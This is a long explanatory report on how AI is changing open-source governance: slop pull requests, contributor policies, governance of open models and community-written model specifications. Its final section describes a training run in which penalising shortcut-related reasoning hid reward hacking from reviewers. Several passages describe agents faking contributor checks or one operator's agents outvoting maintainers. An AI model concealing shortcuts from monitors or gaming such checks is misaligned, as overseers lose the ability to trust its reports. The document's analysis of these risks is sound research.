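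*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the survey had 234 respondents. People with a slop problem may have been more likely to respond. Neither the survey nor the search for labels gives a reliable figure for open source as a whole. Together they suggest that slop is a serious burden for some projects, especially large ones, while maintainers of many others hardly notice it.

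In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in project records rather than in people's opinions of patches. They used data from 294 widely used projects in 2023 and 2024 to predict the figures for 2025, then compared the predictions with the actual figures. The projects received 6.8% more pull requests than predicted, or about 520 more a week. The share they merged was only 1% below the prediction overall, but 18% below it (about nine percentage points) among people who sent a project just one request.

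The researchers couldn't see who had used AI, so other changes in 2025 may explain part of the difference. If AI is the main cause, newcomers suffer most. Some of them will have written their own patches, but a tired reviewer has no quick way to tell.

### Good patches, weaker evidence

Other maintainers, such as de Icaza (2026), welcome the help. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, he estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives for SwiftTerm, a library for adding a command-line window to apps, involve AI. The earliest AI patches he saw, in other people's forks, treated symptoms and weren't worth merging, but over the past year the fixes have become roughly right. Users who would once have only complained now also send a patch, usually for a problem they have actually had.

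Two AI systems review each patch before the maintainer reads it. If the patch's author disappears, he can finish the work himself. He admits that this would be harder in a project whose few maintainers are already overstretched.

Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, also gives some reason for hope. In January 2026 the project stopped paying people who reported security flaws, after AI-generated reports had cut the share of valid ones from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty. By April, according to Zorz, curl's lead developer said the slop had stopped and good reports were increasing, nearly all of them written with AI's help. Ending the payments probably deterred some careless reporters, so better AI may not be the only reason for the improvement.

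Lamb and de Icaza disagree less than they seem to, because a patch can be worth merging even if it shows nothing about the person who sent it. As AI improves, newcomers who don't understand the code will send patches as good as those from newcomers who do. Better models may therefore shorten the queue of patches without restoring the evidence maintainers once used to choose their successors.

The same thing can happen to reviews, which used to be another way for contributors to show good judgement. Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey use AI to help check incoming contributions. Lamb writes that maintainers increasingly approve a change seemingly because an agent approved it. Colleagues then learn very little about a reviewer from a long list of approvals.

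### New rules for contributors

Many projects have yet to decide what to do about AI. In the Linux Foundation survey, 35% had a formal policy that permits AI contributions, and about one in ten banned them (Rudra, *Red Hat Funded a Report*, 2026). Hora and Robbes searched 1,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub and found AI policies in 118 (*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, 2026).

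Robles and German combined those policies with a list that volunteers had collected, which gave them 209 projects. They chose variety over a representative sample, so the counts don't apply to open source in general. Of the 209 projects, 42 ban AI contributions, most often because of the load on maintainers (34 projects), the quality of the code (33) and doubts about copyright (24). Another 34 allow AI on certain conditions, and all 34 expect contributors to understand what they submit.

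A few projects try to protect the training of newcomers. LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, forbids using AI on the easy bugs it sets aside for beginners. The Zig programming language project bans all AI contributions, partly because its maintainers see reviewing a newcomer's first contribution as an investment in a future colleague. Several projects, including NumPy, accept AI-written code if the author discloses it but refuse AI-written bug reports. Tests can catch bad code, but a false bug report wastes the time of whoever looks for the bug.

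Five of the 209 projects exempt trusted contributors from their AI rules. This is sensible, because those people have already shown good judgement. It also lets people who earned their standing before AI arrived use AI freely, while newcomers must earn theirs under tighter restrictions.

| Response | Example | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The Linux kernel asks for a line naming the AI tool and model | Reviewers know what to look out for | It relies on honesty |
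| Cap on open requests | DataFusion allows three at a time | Contributors must choose their best work | It doesn't stop people who send only one |
| Vouching | Ghostty, a terminal program, requires a maintainer's approval before a first pull request | Maintainers review fewer strangers' patches | It favours people whom maintainers already know |
| Invitation only | OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent | Maintainers choose whose code to review | Newcomers can't begin by sending code |
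| No outside code | Ladybird, a web browser | Maintainers have no outside patches to review | It closes the usual route to becoming a maintainer |

Disclosing AI use takes little effort, and 63% of the 229 open-source practitioners whom Afroz and colleagues surveyed said they would be likely to require it. But if disclosure leads to rejection, people who hide their use of AI have an advantage. De Icaza, for example, sent a small, tested fix to the game engine Godot and said that he had used AI. The project rejected it under its AI rules. His team has 60 to 80 such improvements, and he says that teams like his now tend to keep their fixes in private copies. Disclosure works better when it affects only how closely a reviewer checks the contribution.

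Guessing who used AI is also risky. De Icaza, who is Mexican, had AI tidy his English for the post in which he describes all this, and a maintainer who rejects anything that "looks AI" could easily turn away someone who used it only to translate. Maintainers in Raskin and colleagues' study also flagged or closed 82 requests because of the author's profile, for example when a new account had sent several requests in a short time, so being new, which used to earn a contributor some patience, can now count against them.

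A cap restores some of the old constraint on contributors, because someone who can have only three requests open has to decide which ones matter. It suits DataFusion, where individual accounts were sending dozens of requests. It would do less elsewhere, since the 1,786 flagged requests came from 1,074 accounts, most of which had sent only one. Even at DataFusion, the queue was still growing on 1 December.

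With vouching, maintainers decide whether to trust a person before that person's first patch. At Ghostty, newcomers can join discussions and ask a maintainer to vouch for them, after which they can send pull requests without asking again. This should keep out most careless strangers, but it wouldn't have kept out Tan. Chiang (2026) points out in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that restrictions in general reduce the number of submissions, but that the malicious versions of xz and of the packages that spread the Shai-Hulud worm came from accounts that projects already trusted.

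Afroz and colleagues would rather ask contributors to explain why a change is needed and which alternatives they tried. Answering is easy for someone who knows the project but takes a lot of extra work for someone who sends patches to 20 projects. In their survey, 67% said they would be likely to check a contributor's understanding in this or a similar way. An AI agent can write a plausible answer too, and the researchers expect agents to learn to get past these checks. A live conversation would be harder to fake, but few volunteers have time for one with every newcomer.

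### Stewardship communities

The founder of the drawing tool tldraw announced in January 2026 that he would automatically close every pull request from outside contributors, according to RedMonk. GitHub has since made this easier by letting any project turn off pull requests or limit them to collaborators.

The result may be what *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) calls a stewardship community. A small core keeps the authority to write the code, and a wider community shapes the software in other ways, such as reporting problems, testing and discussing what it should do. Their examples include Codex, Ladybird and Ghostty, though Ghostty still lets approved outsiders send code.

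The maintainers of these projects use AI heavily themselves, so they need less outside code. A maintainer who understands a problem can have an agent write the fix in less time than it takes to review a stranger's patch, so the patch isn't worth reviewing even if a person wrote every line of it.

In such a project, Ines, the invented contributor who became an Apache committer, could still have reported that the program was deleting Portuguese poems. A maintainer would have passed her report to an agent and released the fix that afternoon. The poems would have been safe sooner, but Ines would never have written the patch, rewritten it after criticism or learned how the program worked, and the project would have lost a future maintainer.

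Robles and German expect the shortage of successors to be easy to miss. With good agents, one or two people can keep a large project active and apparently healthy, and nobody notices that only they understand it until one of them leaves.

They also expect membership to narrow, because people tend to vouch for others like themselves. This worry has some basis. Terrell and colleagues found a small bias against women outsiders whose gender was visible, even though reviewers could see the women's code. A maintainer who decides before seeing any code has less evidence to correct a first impression.

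The third drawback affects users with unusual needs. Someone who wanted support for a rare language could once write it and offer it to the project, which made the maintainers more likely to agree. In a stewardship community, they can only ask for it. The maintainers could now have an AI agent add the feature with little effort, but they would still have to care about it enough to check the agent's work and maintain the result.

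These predictions can't be tested yet because the projects are too new. A gated project could avoid some of the damage by inviting its best testers and bug reporters to write code, since Apache projects already count testing and bug reporting as merit, but someone has to do this deliberately. Robles and German borrow the word "stewardship" from land trusts, which look after land for the long term and treat training the next stewards as part of the job. A software project can refuse outside code without accepting those duties or any duty to answer to its users.

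### Can an AI agent earn merit?

An agent can already do most of what Ines did in her first year, including answering users' questions and reviewing other people's patches. If merit depends only on the quality of the work, it is hard to explain why a project shouldn't promote an agent that does good work.

One reason is that somebody has to answer for a change that goes wrong. An agent may be able to explain and repair the mistake, but it can't sign the legal agreement that Apache requires of its committers, and it loses nothing if it is banned. Robles and German's policy study found that when an agent chooses and submits a change by itself, there may be no person who directed the submission. They conclude that projects should either require a human operator to take responsibility or refuse such changes. DataFusion asks agents not to open pull requests without meaningful human oversight,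 and the Linux kernel requires a person to sign off AI-assisted work.

*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 projects on GitHub and found none with a complete set of rules on how risky a change is, what evidence it needs and who must confirm it. The paper proposes that each project state these rules in a file that both people and agents can follow. In a test with 15 reviewers, those who had material based on the file identified a change's risk level correctly in 37 of 38 cases, compared with 15 of 37 without it. This suggests that such a file makes the rules easier to apply, but it doesn't show that reviewers would catch more bad code.

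A second difficulty is that an agent's track record may not predict its future work. A person who has sent 200 careful patches will probably be careful with the next one, because skill and habits change slowly. Suppose an account has sent 200 good patches using one model, and its operator then switches to a cheaper one. The account keeps its name and history, but the old patches are now weak evidence of how good the next will be. Changing the agent's instructions or tools could have a similar effect, and other people might not see the change.

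A project could reduce this problem by tying the record to a particular version of a model, its instructions and its operator, and starting a new record when any of them changes. Open weights would help because a project that runs its own copy of a model can keep the exact version it tested. Several projects could also pool their experience of the same version, which they can't do with a human volunteer. A good record still wouldn't rule out a backdoor in the model.

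An AI agent with a stable record could reasonably earn permission to make changes that tests can check almost completely, if a named maintainer answers for it and can switch it off. Giving agents voting rights would be much riskier. Apache gives each committee member one vote because each is a separate person with a separate reputation, but one operator could set up a hundred agents, let them earn merit with good patches, and then outvote everybody else.

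## Who governs open AI projects in practice?

In the Apache and Python projects, contributors who earn authority can change the program everyone uses. Control of a language model is harder to share this way. A team trains the model on expensive computers over weeks or months, and people who arrive later can adapt it but can't change the data it was trained on or its original design.

### Fourteen projects compared

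For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. They began with 250 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, then added some community-driven projects they already knew about because the list had none. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes. One researcher sorted the answers into themes and a second checked the sorting.

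This method is good for learning how projects work but not how common each arrangement is. The developers also described their own projects, and one of the four researchers works at Hugging Face, which built one of the models and coordinated work on another. The study distinguishes five types of governance.

| Who runs the project | Examples | Who has the main say |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta's Llama, Hugging Face's SmolLM | The company's staff |
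| One research institute | Ai2's OLMo, AI Singapore's SEA-LION | The institute, with some influence from partners and donors |
| Several institutes | OpenGPT-X, from ten German organisations | The partners, under a joint agreement |
| Volunteers with a non-profit | EleutherAI's Pythia, SpeakLeash's Bielik | A core group that works for the non-profit or is close to it |
| Volunteers with a company | BigScience's BLOOM | Working groups, with the company able to overrule them |

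The boundaries between types of backing are loose. Aya, a multilingual project with more than 3,000 contributors, is run by the non-profit arm of the company Cohere. The paper classes it as non-profit-backed in one place and company-backed in another.

In all five types, a small group does most of the work before release. Staff at SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, do most of the training; one of them said Poland doesn't have many more experts at that level. About 100 active volunteers have built tools for collecting data and judging its quality, and the community has given more than 60,000 answers to surveys about toxic text. But the founders make the critical decisions about training.

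Far more people take part after release. Meta's interviewee estimated that users had modified and re-uploaded about 60,000 versions of Llama. BAAI, a Beijing institute, published a dataset for the later stages of training, and within three months outside developers had used it on more than 130 models. These people decide what happens to their own versions but have no authority over the next version of Llama.

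Earlier research that Linåker and colleagues cite found that users on Hugging Face gather around a new model and soon leave for a newer one. Ines, the invented Apache contributor, needed nine months to become a committer, and a merit system can't work if most of the community has left by then.

### Why outsiders arrive late

The study attributes this pattern to four properties of the work: how easily outsiders can access it, how much expertise it takes, whether it divides into separate pieces (modularity), and who owns what it depends on.

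Suppose a teacher in Indonesia wants a model to understand Javanese better. She can write 200 test questions at home, which requires knowing the language but not how to train a model. Her questions are useful even if nobody else writes any, and she can give them away because she owns them.

If she wants the developer to train on more Javanese text, all four properties make this harder. The developer has to let her take part. Someone has to predict how the extra text will affect the model's other abilities, which takes rare expertise. The change affects the whole model, so she can't make it separately, and a publisher may own the best texts. Once the developer releases the weights, the work becomes modular again, and she can train her own version without coordinating with anyone.

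Some of these barriers are a choice. A company that keeps its training methods secret could publish them and let more people take part. But openness doesn't make a training run cheaper or easier to divide among strangers. Three projects that gave up most of their secrecy show how much difference openness makes.

### BigScience

BigScience was a year-long workshop that produced BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, in 2022. More than 1,000 people from 250 organisations contributed. The organisers first invited 200 to 300 people and then opened the project to everyone. One organiser spent a lot of time writing personal invitations to people outside the usual networks, for example in South America.

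Volunteers had real influence over the data. The project started with a list of widely spoken languages, and a group of three or more people fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose the sources and guide how the project processed them. They gained authority over their own language's data by taking on work, much as people gain authority at Apache.

Hugging Face had more control over the rest of the BLOOM project. The developers used Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and only Hugging Face dealt with its administrators. Between 12 and 45 of the company's employees worked on the project full-time. The company's chief science officer had the final say, so he could have stopped the release. We could judge the volunteers' power better from how often he overruled a working group than from his title.

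An EleutherAI developer told researchers that BigScience was "done by committee" and that this took a lot of time and produced compromise rather than agreement. He prefers his own organisation's way of working, but his complaint is plausible because contributors with different opinions have to settle on one data mix and one design for a model.

After the workshop ended, contributors took its code and techniques to companies such as Mistral and Cohere, and Hugging Face used the lessons to improve its site. But there was no next version of BLOOM, so people who had earned standing on the project through good judgement had no chance to use it there.

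### EleutherAI

EleutherAI has lasted longer. It began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord and later became a non-profit with paid staff. Its members chose their own training data. They assembled the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, and trained the Pythia models on it.

EleutherAI had to borrow the computers it used to train its models. Stability AI, which makes image generators, supplied them for Pythia, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied them for an earlier model. Either company could have ended a project by taking its computers back. Once a model was finished, EleutherAI's core team could decide whether to publish it.

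Staff keep control of the organisation's two main software libraries, one for training models and one for testing them, because a careless change could break the work of the many people who rely on them. The same developer said that they value the community's input but "we are the decision makers". Volunteers can organise other projects themselves on Discord. If someone suggests an idea that staff have no time for, staff may ask that person to lead it.

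EleutherAI publishes the code of both its training library and its testing library. Anyone can send a pull request to the training library, but outside contributions are rare because few people have the expertise. The testing library attracts more of them because researchers can add a benchmark without knowing how to train a model.

### Marin

Marin goes further by making its research public as it happens. David Hall and Percy Liang started the project at Stanford in 2024, and in 2025 it joined Open Athena, a non-profit that now employs all its full-time engineers. Hall (2026) writes in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that this team grew from one engineer to ten within about a year.

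An experiment in the Marin project begins as a public issue, or discussion page, on GitHub. The project's guidelines ask people to state the problem and what result would settle it. Code then goes through pull requests and review. Before a large training run, the team publishes a forecast of how well the model will learn, and anyone can watch the run live. Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that two earlier runs finished within 1% of their targets. Outsiders have no vote on the forecast, but they can see whether the run met it and whether the team changed it afterwards.

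Despite this openness, Marin is selective about pull requests. Its maintainers are unlikely to merge typo fixes or style changes, which used to be an easy way for newcomers to start. They accept work done with AI agents, but not patches an agent produced in one attempt, because "if your agent can do it in one shot, so can ours".

The team's latest model has 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active at a time. Will Held found most of the data for it. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team collected 152 open datasets, removed duplicates and benchmark answers, and sorted the rest into 200 groups by topic and quality. They then ran just over 1,000 small training experiments with different mixtures of these groups and fitted a formula that predicts benchmark scores from how often each group appears in training.

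Held's team chose the data, but other people influenced the choice. Most of the text came from a handful of laboratories that had already decided what to collect and publish. The formula also favours text that raises scores on the chosen benchmarks, so whoever picks the benchmarks has a lot of influence over the training data. An outsider who cares about Javanese might achieve more by getting a good Javanese test added to the benchmarks than by arguing for particular texts.

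Donors provided the computers. Google lent the chips for the first models. The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, set up by Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, paid for the 535-billion-weight run, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The team had 768 Nvidia chips from mid-July and wanted the best possible model by December. Dial writes that each week the team asked whether to launch or spend another week making training faster. They also stayed close to designs that had worked before, because they might not have had time to recover from a failed run. The supply of chips therefore affected the design, even though the donor did not choose it.

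Training decisions can be too urgent for a community vote. Marin researchers trained their first model, with 8 billion weights, in phases "not planned in advance", changing the data several times as their schedule changed and new datasets appeared. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that training of the next model, with 32 billion weights, started in June 2025, when many students were leaving for the summer. Hall recalls that one full-time person was not enough to look after it once its error rate began to jump. A team that had to hold a 72-hour vote, as Apache projects usually do for releases, would have to leave its chips idle or let a faulty run continue.

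Outsiders started to contribute only after about two years. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, says that Snowball, a 67-billion-weight model released in October 2026, was the first to receive substantial contributions from researchers outside Open Athena and Stanford. One taught it to correct its mistakes, another made it better at using a command line, and a third worked on the software for reinforcement learning. All three worked on post-training, the stage after the model has learned from its main dataset, when experiments are cheaper and people can run them separately.

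Marin has published its methods from the start, so secrecy can't explain the delay. Marin is only one project, and its very small staff may have had little time to help newcomers. Still, the delay suggests that the cost of training and the expertise it requires would keep most people out even if every company published its methods.

Snowball's development also gives a hint of how a merit system for models might work. The team produced more than 100 post-trained versions and published a family tree of the 14 that led to the released one. Some steps used model merging, which combines the weights of separately trained versions, so different people's work can sometimes end up in the same model. Reviewers can't read a change in weights, so Marin's developers compare versions on a public set of tests. Contributors can then see how their version did and whether the team used it.

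Open Athena is in the best position to stop a release, since it employs the engineers and published Snowball from its own Hugging Face account. But Marin publishes code, data recipes and checkpoints, so outsiders with enough chips could continue the work from whatever was already public.

Public research doesn't guarantee that anyone will check a model's safety. Marin warned in its model card that its 32-billion-parameter model had undergone no safety tuning or evaluation. Users could see this, but they would have had to do the tuning and evaluation themselves.

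Feuer puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The larger model finished its main training on 5 November 2026, and Dial places it among models "approaching the frontier" rather than those meant to be users' first choice. It still needs post-training, and Feuer says the public software for this is immature and good public data is scarce.

### PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle

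Merit systems work much better for AI frameworks, the software developers use to write and train models. A contributor can fix one function in PyTorch, test it on a single machine and send it for review, and maintainers can undo the change if it causes trouble. PyTorch began at Meta and now belongs to a foundation. Maintainer posts belong to individuals rather than to their employers. Each part of the project has its own maintainers, a smaller group of core maintainers oversees them, and one lead maintainer settles disputes they can't resolve.

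Qiu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *From Collaboration to Regulation*, compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, which Google started, and Paddle, from the Chinese company Baidu. They collected 109 documents and traced their history through more than 1,700 commits. They sorted the rules using a framework from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. The framework separates, for example, rules about which roles exist from rules about what a person may do and what result is acceptable.

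The researchers found 17 themes. All three projects had rules for submitting code and for deciding whether it was good enough. These rules generally appeared early, and the projects revised them often. Rules about roles and hierarchy varied much more, and many appeared later and then changed little. Newcomers could therefore often read how to submit a fix before the project had documented how to gain authority.

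The study covers what the projects wrote down, so it can't show that they promoted the right people. All three projects are large and have company backing, and a small library might not need so many rules. But the projects show that engineers from competing companies can build essential AI software together under public rules, which has rarely happened with a leading model.

The maintainer of a framework can decide how a function works for thousands of developers, including those who train frontier models, but she has no say in which texts they train on or whether they publish the weights.

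### Models that companies develop alone

Most open-weight models come from a developer that trains them privately and then publishes the weights. That developer chooses the data, controls or rents the computers, and decides on the release. This is faster than working through a committee, and it is clear who was responsible if something goes wrong.

These companies mainly offer the right to copy. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), which describes a 400-billion-weight model from Arcee, justifies open weights on the grounds that organisations need models they can audit, host and adapt on systems they own. A bank can do all of this without having a say in how Arcee trains its next model.

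Some companies consult outsiders before release, but they choose whom to ask. Hugging Face gave several start-ups an unfinished version of SmolLM and used their comments to improve the final one. AI Singapore has worked with the teams behind Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on South-East Asian languages. Companies can also restrict who gets a copy. A developer at Ant Group, a Chinese company, told Linåker and colleagues that he couldn't apply for a Llama licence because his identity documents showed he was in mainland China.

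The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that promotes open AI, distinguishes two kinds of project in its rules. It runs "managed" projects itself and requires their decisions to be community-driven. "Supported" projects remain under a member's control, but the member must say who leads the project, how it makes decisions and how people can contribute. This lets outsiders find out how much power they could have before they spend months on the work, although the requirement itself doesn't give them any.

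### Training on many owners' computers

Open AI projects could reduce the influence of any one computer owner by training models on computers that belong to many people. This is difficult because chips normally exchange results after every training step, which requires very fast connections inside one building.

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used a method from Google DeepMind to get round this. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and then all the sites average their changes. For INTELLECT-1, in 2024, the sites averaged their changes every 100 steps and sent each number in one byte instead of four. This cut the data they exchanged by a factor of about 400 (100 × 4), enough for ordinary internet connections between continents to handle it.

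INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion weights and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Meta used about 600 times as much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B the same year, by the usual estimate of six calculations per weight per token. INTELLECT-1 was therefore a successful demonstration but nowhere near the frontier.

The company started its next model, INTELLECT-2, in 2025 from a 32-billion-weight Alibaba model. Volunteers' computers attempted problems, and the company used the attempts for reinforcement learning. This method suits scattered computers because each attempt is separate, though the company had to check for fake ones. INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, only about two points more than the Alibaba model.

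INTELLECT-3, from November 2025, was much stronger than the first two models. It had 106 billion weights and scored about 91% on the same contest. Prime Intellect went back to centralized training for it, starting from a Z.ai model and using 512 GPUs in a single cluster. Better starting models and methods explain part of the improvement, so we can't attribute it all to the cluster. Prime Intellect has also described adopting Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, which pack many chips closely together, for its next generation of models. It still mentions "globally distributed inference", but inference means running a finished model, which is easier to distribute than training.

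Distributed training also changes who can stop a project, but it doesn't necessarily give anyone a vote. Prime Intellect chose INTELLECT-1's data and wrote the software. The owner of a machine could withdraw it, but the run would continue. Each owner therefore has less power than Marin's donor, because Marin depends on a few large gifts. Contributors could demand votes in proportion to the computing power they supply, but this would give the richest the most votes.

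INTELLECT-1 would have been hard to keep private because each training site held a full copy of the weights. This protects a project against a sponsor that later decides against releasing the model. The same arrangement would be dangerous if a test during training showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, since every site would already have it. Governments would also find a treaty on frontier training harder to enforce if the work were spread across many sites, because they could no longer rely on watching a few large data centres.

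### OpenCog Hyperon

OpenCog Hyperon avoids some of these problems by using a different kind of AI. It is the successor to OpenCog, which the researcher Ben Goertzel and others began in 2008. Hyperon stores facts and rules in a graph of symbols called the Atomspace, which developers search with programs written in a language called MeTTa. The graph can also hold neural networks and programs that evolve by trial and error.

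One of its methods, probabilistic logic networks, draws conclusions from uncertain facts. Suppose 10% of a town's residents cycle, 80% of those cyclists own a helmet, and 20% of all residents own one. Given that 90% of a club's members cycle, the system has to estimate how many members own a helmet.

1. Cyclists with helmets make up 8% of the town (10% × 80%), so the other 12% who own one don't cycle. That is 12 ÷ 90, or about 13%, of the non-cyclists.
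2. If the club's members are like other cyclists and non-cyclists, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.13 ≈ 0.73, or 73%.

A reader can follow each step and object to the assumption in the second one, since people who join a cycling club may favor helmets more than other cyclists do. A contributor could then add a better fact or rule. Maintainers can review that change much as they review ordinary code, so a merit system suits Hyperon better than it suits a language model.

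Users can supply their own knowledge and run small experiments on an ordinary computer. The code is public, so nobody can stop people from using existing versions, but maintainers decide what goes into the official one. Goertzel's ideas guide the design, and SingularityNET, the organisation he leads, pays for much of the development. Outsiders can therefore improve a part of the system more easily than they can change its direction.

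Hyperon is a set of tools for building AI, not a trained model with a benchmark score, so we can't say how many months it is behind the frontier. Its developers released an early alpha version in 2024, for research rather than everyday use. It has shown nothing like the range of a leading language model, which can write software, discuss medicine and translate Javanese without anyone entering the facts by hand. Developers can connect Hyperon to a language model to fill this gap, but then they depend on whoever trained that model.

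## Can a community set an AI system's values and check that it keeps them?

Few communities can pay for a large training run, but writing down how a model should behave costs very little. Volunteers could do this even for a model that somebody else trains, if the developer agrees to follow what they write. They would also need to check that each new version behaves as specified, because a model may not follow even well-written rules.

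### Rules that change by proposal and vote

A community can treat a behaviour specification much like code. It publishes the text, anyone can propose a change, members debate and vote on it, and the project keeps every earlier version. Open-source projects already edit their governance rules this way. Noori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Behavioral Baseline for Collective Governance in Software Projects*, counted 3,889 recorded changes to the governance files of 710 projects.

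A community can start from an existing statement of values. Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec* reports that OpenAI has put its specification in the public domain, so anyone can copy and change it. According to Lawfare, only OpenAI and Anthropic publish stand-alone values documents that they use in training. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as an evolving document with a process for changing individual parts, but the company runs that process.

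A community needs to word its principles specifically. *C3AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity made a model relatively harmless, but specific principles better steered the details of its behaviour. For example, "Care about patients" doesn't specify whether a model may state the usual dose of a painkiller.

The closest thing to this process in practice is a small trial on Discord. In *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025), members of six communities redesigned a shared chatbot over five days. When a member proposes a change, the software generates example situations that show how the bot would respond, picking ones likely to reveal a badly worded instruction or a disagreement between members. Members discuss the cases, vote on them, edit the instructions and put the new version live once enough of them agree. In a separate experiment,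 participants found these cases better than ordinary test cases at exposing problems and differences of opinion.

Debating specific cases is worth copying, because people who all support "respect users' privacy" may disagree about how to answer a worried parent who asks about a teenager's messages. But the Discord members changed only the bot's written instructions, which they could test immediately and undo. Training a new rule into the weights is slower, and its effects are harder to see.

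### When the public wrote a model's rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, trained a model on rules from the public. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They left out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

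Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They normally had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that training couldn't meet, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

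To choose among the 275, the researchers sorted participants into groups that had voted alike, which gave them two groups. They then scored each statement:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A has 70 members and group B has 30. If 95% of A and 30% of B agree with a statement, about three-quarters of all participants support it, yet it scores only 0.29. If 90% of each group agree, it scores 0.81. The researchers kept statements that scored above about 0.72. They chose this cut-off so that the public's rules would contain as many separate ideas as Anthropic's own rules, which contained 95.

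The researchers used Constitutional AI to train one model on each set of rules. In this method, a model writes pairs of answers, an AI picks the one that better fits a written principle, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like those picked. The two models had the same training data, settings and random seeds, so any difference between them should come from the rules.

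About half the ideas in the two sets of rules overlapped. The public put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's rules was less biased in all nine categories, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and people who compared their answers found them about equally helpful and harmless.

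This is good evidence that ordinary people can write usable rules without making a model less capable. It is much weaker evidence that the model followed them, because Huang and colleagues didn't measure that directly. The researchers also had a lot of discretion in merging and rewording statements, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between rules. Nobody voted on which rules should take priority, although deciding that is the hardest part of writing a specification. For example, one of the researchers' own starting statements said the AI should protect free speech even when content is offensive, while another said it should not say racist or sexist things.

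The experiment gave the public no lasting role either. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's later 79-page constitution for not mentioning the experiment.

OpenAI's successor project, *Collective alignment* (2025), influenced the Model Spec, a specification that the company uses. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. The company's GPT-5 Thinking model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

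The 80% figure partly reflects GPT-5 Thinking itself. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the model on human preference data, so the model may have interpreted vague rules in ways people tend to like. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI consulted the participants about a live specification but gave them no vote on it, and nobody asked them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

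### Who should vote

Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, objects that a few private firms are writing rules for public life without citizens' input. An open project could repeat this mistake on a smaller scale if only its contributors vote on the system's values. Contributors know what training can achieve and have a track record in the project, but their skill doesn't give them the legitimacy to set those values alone.

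Users have a better claim to set a model's values, since the results affect them. But fake users are easy to create, and many of the people a model affects, such as hospital patients, never use it.

A project can't list everyone affected, but it can pay for a random sample of the population, as Huang and colleagues roughly did. A sample is also harder to infiltrate than an open vote, because the organisers choose whom to invite and an attacker can't sign up a thousand accounts. But this gives the organisers power, since they draw the sample and frame the questions. Leaving out people who don't know about generative AI, for instance, excludes some people who will encounter it only through a hospital or a benefits office.

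*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that citizens and a deliberating committee repeatedly draft, test and revise the rules for a model built for their country. The rules stayed stable in a test that assumed half of the citizens were acting maliciously but gave well-meaning people 75% of the committee's seats. Much of the protection therefore depends on choosing an honest committee, and a government that wants to control the model has a reason to interfere with that choice.

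Even an honest vote can treat a minority badly. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that Collective Constitutional AI involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring method helps a minority only if its members vote alike on enough subjects to form their own group. Suppose 3% of users are blind and are spread evenly between the two groups. If they all reject a rule and everyone else accepts it, the rule still scores 0.94 (0.97 × 0.97).

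The best arrangement is probably a paid random sample that votes on values, with contributors advising it on what they can train and test. It would also need a few protections that an ordinary majority can't remove, such as a rule that the model must work with screen readers.

### Why nobody can review a change in weights

Comparing the weights of two versions of a model shows changes to billions of numbers, but nobody can tell from those changes whether the new version flatters users more.

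A change can also affect behaviour far from its target, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed. Unplanned effects can also be milder. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the public asked for impartiality, but the resulting model also changed in ways they had not voted for. It declined more political questions, and its answers matched Americans' opinions less well, by two to three percentage points, for every political group from very conservative to very liberal.

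Changes to the reward can also mislead reviewers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, so a reviewer who read only the reasoning might have thought the model had become more honest.

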